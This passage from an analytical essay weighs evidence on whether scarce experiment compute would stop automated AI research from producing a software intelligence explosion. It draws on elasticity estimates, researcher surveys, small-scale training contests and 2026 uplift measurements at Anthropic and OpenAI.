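The belief that SlowCorp would struggle is therefore compatible with a strong bottleneck, and a low σ would make SlowCorp struggle more. The post acknowledges this possibility with a comparison to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will harvest much less, but a hundred times the usual water will hardly increase the harvest.

The post replies that AI researchers have worked with vastly different amounts of compute since AlexNet, so there is no narrow range in which labour and compute happen to be balanced. This is the same as Greenblatt's historical objection, so the thought experiment depends heavily on that objection and is less persuasive if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

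The post discusses other reasons why losing labour might do more harm than gaining it does good. Each added person helps less than the last, so SlowCorp has a fifth of the normal workforce while AutomatedCorp has fifty times the normal workforce. A week may be too short to start a project properly, though the reader can give SlowCorp two weeks instead. Losing a few exceptional researchers might slow a company more than raising everyone else to their level would speed it up.

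The post also describes hypothetical aliens who have as much compute as we do, but whose researchers think 50 times more slowly and are no better than our median researcher. For them, reaching our level would be much like automating research is for us, and they could use the same bottleneck arguments to predict that it would help little. Unless we have specific evidence that faster and better thinking stops helping near the human level, we should be as wary of this prediction about automation as they should be of theirs.

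Davidson thinks a similar example is probably the best argument against the version of the bottleneck based on near-frontier experiments. A defender of that version could reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas our researchers want more. But Davidson thinks extra chips would help even very slow thinkers, since they could run automated searches for better designs and run every experiment at a large scale. Evolution, after all, produced intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error and almost no thought.

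### What AI researchers guessed

Forethought interviewed the five researchers in March 2024. In the scenario with 900 times the cognitive labour, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the AI copies of each employee would run on separate chips. The researchers estimated how long the company would take to make progress that would otherwise take several years.

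| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in about 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, but only one researcher expected more than 10. With 900 times the labour and equal weights in a CES function, a tenfold speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, and a twentyfold speed-up to about −0.07. A threefold speed-up would require a σ below 0.7. On this model, most of the answers suggest a stronger bottleneck than Davidson expects.

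That reading probably makes the bottleneck look too strong, because the researchers were estimating the pace of all AI progress, including gains from new chips. If new chips normally account for half of that progress and automation doesn't affect their supply, an overall speed-up of 3.3 times requires software to progress 5.7 times as fast. The estimates also cover several years, during which good ideas would become harder to find.

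The researchers disagreed even more about where the gains would come from. Their estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold. One thought that better assigning people and chips to projects could make a whole project 10 to 100 times as fast, while another thought it hardly mattered. One said many people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI systems that chose more of those could have a large effect.

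Forethought found the five respondents through its authors' professional contacts and believes they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. None of them had seen anything like a 900-fold increase in labour. Their answers are some evidence that people who run experiments expect abundant thinking to help but not to remove the need for compute. These answers can't settle whether σ is 0.7 or close to 1, and Davidson's view of the speed ceiling relies on similar guesses.

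### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

More recently, AI's success in mathematics has persuaded some observers that automated researchers will bring rapid progress. One is Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected AI systems to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

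Patel points out that AI systems could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. They did so by persistently combining known ideas, despite having little ability to pose deep new questions. He thinks persistently combining known ideas will be even more useful in AI research, where companies care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it.

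However, checking an idea usually takes much less compute in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem using mainly inference compute, but to try thousands of training methods it also needs experiment compute, unless it can predict which ones will fail.

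Sholto Douglas, whose remark about compute for Gemini featured in the case for a strong bottleneck, also gives a historical example that suggests the bottleneck is weak. In Patel's essay, he argues that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did. If so, better thinking could have produced a major advance sooner with the hardware then available. But the successful combination of ideas is easy to pick out in hindsight, and researchers at the time might have had to test many others that looked just as promising.

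*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that used perhaps as much as $100,000 worth of chip time, a tiny sum for an AI company. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which had contributed more to progress in the initial training of language models. They found that better data had contributed more, mainly because researchers had improved their methods for filtering text and generating artificial examples.

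The study suggests that researchers need little compute to answer some useful questions about training. But Patel and Han compared methods that others had already developed, and finding new ones may take many more experiments. Patel expects AI that is very good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, remains more sceptical. He debated the question with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil meant something like ten years of progress in six months on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

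Erdil's range overlaps with the 10–40% that Davidson gave in 2025, although Davidson set no date. The chance that companies will not automate AI research within three years lowers Erdil's estimate, so his odds of an explosion once they have automated it should be somewhat higher.

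## Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Whitfill and Wu have two estimates of σ, and which one applies depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn what works at full scale from experiments of a fixed, modest size, the right input to the model is compute, and the estimate is well above 1. If a useful experiment has to grow in step with the largest training run, the right input is near-frontier experiments, and the estimate is near zero. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether useful experiments have to grow in this way.

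Suppose a company has 1,000 units of experiment compute a year, its largest training run takes 100 units, and its researchers can learn what they need from tests 1% of that size. Each test takes one unit, so the company can run 1,000 a year. The table shows how many tests it could run if algorithms became ten times as efficient, and how many if the company also bought ten times as many chips and made its largest run ten times as big.

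| What a useful test needs | Better algorithms | Better algorithms and more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Enough compute to reach a fixed capability | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| A fixed amount of compute | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% of the compute in the largest run | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Better algorithms alone relieve the shortage only in the top row, which is the case Davidson has in mind. The middle row matches Whitfill and Wu's model with compute as the input, and the bottom row matches their model with near-frontier experiments. In both of these rows, the company could run only 1,000 tests without new chips, but the two models imply opposite conclusions about whether extra thinking could make up for that.

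The 1% figure could change. Whitfill and Wu multiply the ratio of research compute to training compute by x, which represents how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If tests a thousandth the size of the largest run are reliable, x is 1,000. A constant x affects neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion.

AI researchers who were better at extrapolating from small tests would raise x. Moving from tests at 1% of the largest run to tests at 0.1% would allow ten times as many tests and raise the speed ceiling tenfold. But for the number of tests to keep pace with algorithmic efficiency, the tests would have to keep shrinking relative to the largest run. Starting from 1%, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would require tests that are reliable at 0.01%.

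### The past decade as a test

In his Forethought note, Davidson gives two replies to the claim that only near-frontier experiments count. He first suggests that researchers might extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He then argues that the claim "proves too much". Near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

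However, the number of near-frontier experiments each leading company can run may matter more than the world's total. If a company's spending on each model rises from $1 million to $100 million, it can still spend another 50% of that amount on 500 tests, each 0.1% of the size of the full run. It can therefore run as many near-frontier experiments as before, even if fewer companies can afford them. Growing budgets could have protected the leading companies from the shortage in this way.

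Growing staff could also have hidden the effect of running fewer near-frontier experiments. Suppose the number of these experiments fell by two-thirds over the decade, effective labour grew tenfold, as Davidson guesses, and σ is 0.7. If labour and experiments have equal weight today, research output still roughly tripled, because additional researchers made up for the missing experiments. If they had equal weight at the start of the decade, output hardly changed.

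Even tripling research output would not have been enough to keep progress steady, because ideas get harder to find. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it rose about 59,000-fold in ten years. Tripling research output could sustain that only if returns to research (r) were about 9, far above the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use. If labour grew a hundredfold, r would still have to be about 3.5. Staff growth alone therefore explains the progress poorly, and Davidson's reply is a good one if new research produced all the measured gains in efficiency.

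### Do algorithms work better at larger scale?

Experiments may not have produced all of the apparent progress in software. Some algorithms save the same proportion of compute in every training run, while others save a larger proportion in larger runs. With the second kind, a company can gain more from an old discovery just by training bigger models, and the extra gain looks like new software progress.

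In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that the training of language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have suggested 21.7 times.

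In training runs with transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the transformers improved faster as compute grew. According to the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in a transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. A transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017 improved almost as fast as a modern one, so those refinements seem to help about equally at every scale.

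Extended to the compute of a leading model in 2023, the curves imply a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of this gain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, reports a gain of only 155-fold over the same years, or 1.6-fold a year, for training runs fixed at about 10^18 operations.

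The larger figure depends on extending the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold. The researchers also found little previous work on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

If the smaller figure is roughly right, Davidson's appeal to history is much weaker. Ten years of progress at 1.6-fold a year is about 110-fold, not 59,000-fold. If labour grew a hundredfold while the number of near-frontier experiments fell to a third, r would need to be only about 1.5, an ordinary value. If labour grew tenfold, r would still need to be about 4. Progress may have kept its pace because training runs grew, and that growth also made near-frontier experiments scarcer.

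### Would cheap tests have found the big advances?

An advantage that grows with scale can still show up in a small test. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute even at the easier of two accuracy targets. They measured the transformer's steeper scaling slope in three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100. A company that tested every idea at several small sizes and compared the slopes might find such an advance without near-frontier experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance that the transformer would do better and how to tune it.

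The other big change shows how small tests can mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used fairly small training runs to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Their rule worked well at the scales they had tested but wasted more and more compute above them, until researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient at the scale of 2023. Later studies traced the error to the small size of the runs, but also to uncounted parameters and a poorly chosen training schedule. More careful analysis might therefore have avoided part of the error without larger experiments, and Davidson expects abundant thinking to bring gains of this kind.

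Henry Josephson is more doubtful about small tests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago divided published advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. On a model with 165 million parameters, three advances from the first group together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Josephson credits the second group, mostly the transformer and its derivatives, with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more and perhaps 99% of all progress.

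One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 on small models that had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. But the classification comes mainly from reading papers rather than from testing each advance at several sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer has a clear advantage in very small models.

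Josephson also responds to Davidson's point about the past decade. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small compared with a frontier training run but huge by the standards of a few years ago, and Josephson thinks it is probably large enough to show which ideas will scale. This would explain why progress continued, but it is inconsistent with the strict near-frontier view. If a useful test needs a fixed amount of compute rather than a fixed share of the largest run's compute, companies can run more useful tests whenever they buy more chips.

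DeepSeek's experience also suggests that a company does not need the most compute to find advances that work best at scale. The final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. Josephson notes that the most important innovations in V3 depend on scale. But these figures exclude the experiments behind each model, which could have used far more compute than the final run.

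Small tests can also make an idea look better than it would be at large scale. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This mistake is easier to correct than the opposite one, because a company can drop the idea after one medium-sized test, but it may never run a larger test of an idea that looks bad in a small one.

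### What has a small-scale contest produced?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Fairly simple changes, such as adopting a new software library, produced about 21-fold of that improvement.

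At least one discovery from the contest, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters during training, has proved useful in much larger models. The Chinese developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also reports that the contest's improvements helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters about as much as one with 124 million. This is good evidence that results from some small experiments carry over to larger models, but even 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale. Unlike the transformer, none of them clearly becomes much more valuable with scale.

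AI agents can now run this kind of research in bulk. By March 2026 they had contributed to four of the records. None of these contributions involved a deep idea, though METR thought four were too few to show that people do better. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two weeks of work by two agents on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents carried out about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and beat the best human result of 2,990 steps by reaching 2,930. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, about 82% of the way from the starting point of 3,290 to a human record of 2,600.

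Such a search is practical only because each run uses so little compute. A test a thousand times as large would still need only about 0.05% as many chip hours as DeepSeek-V3's final run, but 10,000 such tests would need five times as many as the final run. If tests had to be that large, automated researchers would have to predict which ideas would fail instead of trying them all. There is plenty of room to improve on people at this, since two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

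### What scale dependence means for automated researchers

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), researcher James Tillman estimates that efficiency has doubled about every 7 months since 2017, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower progress would still have come from the transformer. His estimates use figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper.

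Tillman suspects the true difference is larger. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Two other studies found that this gain grows with compute, and estimated it at 7-fold and 20-fold at the scales they examined.

More compute also makes this kind of algorithm easier to find. Tillman points out that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets would have to recognise important ideas while the benefits were still small. Tillman and Davidson discussed this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast released in November, where they also argued for making AI companies'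 data on these questions public.

Tillman does not think scale dependence clearly makes an explosion less likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, an explosion that begins after several more years of compute growth might draw on many more ideas than researchers have today. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide in either direction.

Davidson now takes the problem more seriously than he did in 2025. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Halving the range of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold of 1, even if labour could replace experiments completely.

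This is a shortage of training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate bottleneck from experiment compute. If researchers could predict the result of every experiment, they would not need experiment compute, but a company would still have to train a larger model to get the larger gain from an existing algorithm. With a fixed stock of chips, the alternative is to find new algorithms that help at the present scale.

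Ho had reached a similar view in February. He thought software was improving perhaps tenfold a year, probably faster than earlier studies of an explosion had assumed, which would raise their estimates of r. But those studies had also credited research with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, he considered an explosion less likely than he had before, and put the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

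### How much comes from better data?

Better training data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models on every combination of seven published designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found that data had contributed more than model design. With 10^19 operations of training compute, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The gains were mostly independent, so researchers could improve the data without changing the model.

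The division depends on what counts as data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues that much of the apparent gain since GPT-2 came from using text better, by choosing the right amount and not repeating it many times. It estimates the gain from better text alone at about two- to fourfold. Patel and Han tested their models on fairly easy questions in English, which may favour particular kinds of text.

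If data is the main source of progress, the compute bottleneck could be weaker than we would expect from the history of algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could improve data by simple trial and error, training a model on each version and comparing the results. Ho adds that AI became more capable in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need larger runs. He suggests that a company might even achieve an explosion by building better environments for reinforcement learning.

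Trial and error with data takes little compute only if results from small models carry over to large ones, and they may not. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Tillman cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds, a researcher who relied on small tests would choose the wrong data for the largest run.

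Some gains from data also depend on already having a larger model. In distillation, a company trains a small model on the output of a big one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. This counts as a large gain in efficiency if we ignore the compute used to train BERT, but it does not show how to build a model more capable than BERT with the compute BERT used.

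Davidson expects data to become harder to improve once AI systems surpass the best human experts. Companies now get better data largely by filtering what people have written, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from existing software. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to produce better examples than those they learned from, often by thinking for longer, which takes scarce compute. Davidson expects this to cause a one-time slowdown, after which progress could still accelerate. He adds that data in many areas is already close to the level of the best experts, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

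## What does the evidence from AI companies in 2026 show?

In 2026, AI systems took over enough of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI that outsiders could look for a compute bottleneck in the companies' figures. If labour and experiments are strong complements, a company's researchers should become much more productive while its models improve only a little faster than before. Anthropic's figures seem to fit this pattern. In October, its staff guessed that AI made them about twelve times as fast at their own work, but its models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

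### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The second figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

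METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR included models Anthropic never released and dated each model from the day most employees could use it.

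The 95% interval for this figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for errors in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", drawing partly on evidence they could not publish, and said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

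METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's estimate was similar, with its public risk report in August putting the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. This is only partial confirmation, because both organisations relied on Anthropic's data.

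Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. An outsider would need both to estimate σ. The public has only METR's conclusion, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises as no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), gives computing power and data as examples of bottlenecks that METR did not find.

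### How much faster do researchers work?

The twelvefold figure is much weaker evidence. It comes from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji to rate how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the polls as "very loose evidence".

In an earlier Anthropic survey, from March 2026, the median answer was that AI made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor record of judging their own gains.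 In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Measures of researchers' output give lower numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated what that increase in code would imply for *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output.

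Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and they now produce eight times as much code. If coding and other work combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa's estimates change little if the two are complements or substitutes, ranging from 2.75 to 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If they are complements, researchers move time from coding to other work, which is now the bottleneck, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough.

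The quality of the code matters more. Uplift is between about 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code. If AI also makes code 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, a rough figure from METR's 2025 experiment, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, and AI help with other work would raise it. These calculations also imply that the elasticity between coding and the rest of a researcher's work is probably at least 0.5, but this is not evidence about how well labour can replace experiments.

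METR has since tried to measure such gains directly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

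Kwa's method, which takes the square root of the increase in code output, also gives about 1.8. Code output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had Opus 4.6, to 8 times two quarters later, a 3.2-fold increase. One pilot on one coding task can't confirm the method. Still, both figures suggest that successive models are bringing large gains, though smaller than the staff polls imply.

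### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI has published two reports on how AI is changing its research. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

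*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) shows that the gains are uneven. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The low success rate at writing code suggests that the agents lack skill, which more experiment compute would not directly fix.

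The increase in experiments is harder to interpret. It could mean that researchers had been short of time to set experiments up, that they now run smaller ones, or that OpenAI has more chips. One Anthropic researcher gave METR the first explanation. Coding up an idea used to take one or two days, so people left some experiments undone, and with AI help they now run far more of them. Labour had been the scarce input for those experiments, but they may have been small, so this doesn't show that labour can replace near-frontier experiments.

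Running the agents also takes a growing amount of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of this compute a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is comparable to a researcher's pay. Some used as much as $23,000 worth a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues).

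That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100% now. We would expect this growth if AI labour were a good substitute for experiments, but also if agents had only just become good enough to replace human work. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether OpenAI took the chips from experiments, which it hasn't disclosed.

### Does the gap reveal a compute bottleneck?

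As an example, Anthropic's two figures can be used to calculate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive labour and experiment compute. Growth in staff and compute had kept progress fairly steady before 2026, so we can treat that growth as the baseline. If AI then multiplied cognitive labour by twelve while experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, and research output doubled, the CES function gives a σ of about 0.55 for a compute share of a half and about 0.83 for a share of two-thirds.

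The table shows the σ at which research output exactly doubles, for three sizes of uplift and three compute shares. The highest share, three-quarters, is the higher of Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for OpenAI.

| Increase in labour | Compute share 1/2 | Compute share 2/3 | Compute share 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.0 | Perfect substitutes | Impossible |
| 8 times | 0.59 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.1 |

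Even if we accept the twelvefold figure, labour and compute could be either complements or substitutes, depending on the compute share, which outsiders can only estimate. Uncertainty about overall progress matters just as much. With a compute share of a half, a 1.3-fold acceleration in overall progress would imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.3, and a threefold acceleration would imply about 0.84.

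METR's conclusion about bottlenecks counts against the lowest values. If σ is 0.55 and the compute share is a half, the speed ceiling is 2.3. Unlimited AI labour could then make Anthropic's research only about 16% faster than it already is, and METR would have missed a bottleneck that was about to stop the acceleration. If σ is 0.83 and the share is two-thirds, the ceiling is 6.9, which leaves plenty of room for another year of acceleration.

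There are also at least four ways to explain the gap without a strong compute bottleneck.

**The uplift may be overstated.** If AI multiplies labour by four and output doubles, σ is 1, assuming a compute share of a half. Kwa cites a rough Cobb–Douglas formula from Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, in which a 3.5-fold uplift doubles the speed of research. If uplift is only 2.5-fold, Kwa's central estimate, labour can't explain the whole acceleration. Even if labour and compute were perfect substitutes, output would rise only 1.75-fold with a compute share of a half.

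The October poll was about the most capable model Anthropic had at the time, but the models METR measured came from research done months earlier with weaker tools. METR's figure also covers a year of progress, during which uplift was rising quickly. The March survey may therefore be the better match, and its answer of four again gives a σ of 1 with a compute share of a half. The baselines also differ, since staff presumably compared working with AI to working without it, whereas METR compared the past year with a period when researchers already had some AI help.

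**Human bottlenecks.** If coding is half of a researcher's work, and AI makes it twelve times as fast but doesn't help with the other half, researchers who need the two in fixed proportions get 1.85 times as much done, even with unlimited compute. That would account for nearly the whole gap. Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement, and METR reported in November that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If human judgement is the scarce input, progress could speed up sharply once AI can supply that judgement.

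**Growth in compute.** Anthropic's models were improving partly because it trained them with more compute, and METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up. If training compute and better software had each contributed half of the earlier progress, software must now be improving three times as fast for total progress to have doubled. The implied σ then rises from 0.55 to 0.84 if the compute share is a half, and from 0.83 to about 1.6 if it is two-thirds.

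Changes in experiment compute could raise or lower the estimate of σ. If Anthropic had 50% more experiment compute than the earlier trend implied, some of the acceleration came from extra experiments, and σ would be about 0.3 with a compute share of a half. If it had 25% less because agents were using the chips, σ would be about 0.69. We can't tell from METR's published conclusion about training compute which of these happened.

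The gap between individual uplift and overall progress is therefore poor evidence of a compute bottleneck. The acceleration itself is more informative, because it sets a lower limit on σ that doesn't depend on the staff polls. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it made progress 1.8 times as fast. With experiment compute on trend, the maximum speed-up from extra labour must then be at least 1.8 times, however much labour increased. This requires σ to be at least 0.46 if the compute share is a half, and at least 0.59 if it is two-thirds.

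This counts against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate, but the manufacturing figure of 0.7 is still possible. The limit would be lower if METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's part in it. It also depends on AI working like additional researchers. If AI mainly helps people learn more from each experiment, for instance by choosing better ones, progress could have sped up even if σ is near zero.

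There is some evidence that AI is starting to make better research decisions than human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

### Is the acceleration sustaining itself?

Better AI tools can speed up a company's research without starting a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI companies are to an acceleration that would sustain itself without any growth in staff or compute.

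Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

returns to research × increase in research effort per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had each been growing about threefold a year. They estimate from the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one unit of natural logarithm) adds about 6.5 points. So the condition holds if one more point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

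To estimate how much each point now adds to engineers' uplift from AI, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that engineers got no clear uplift at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift, the figure from Anthropic's survey, at the end. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

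The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, because it treats a gain in engineers' productivity as an equal gain in research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold uplift would raise research effort by about 5% a point. But the effect of each point is growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Uplift would have had to be about twelvefold to reach the threshold over the same 16 points. That is also the figure from Anthropic's October poll, but the model in that poll was presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the poll has the weaknesses of self-reports.

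The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. In a research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

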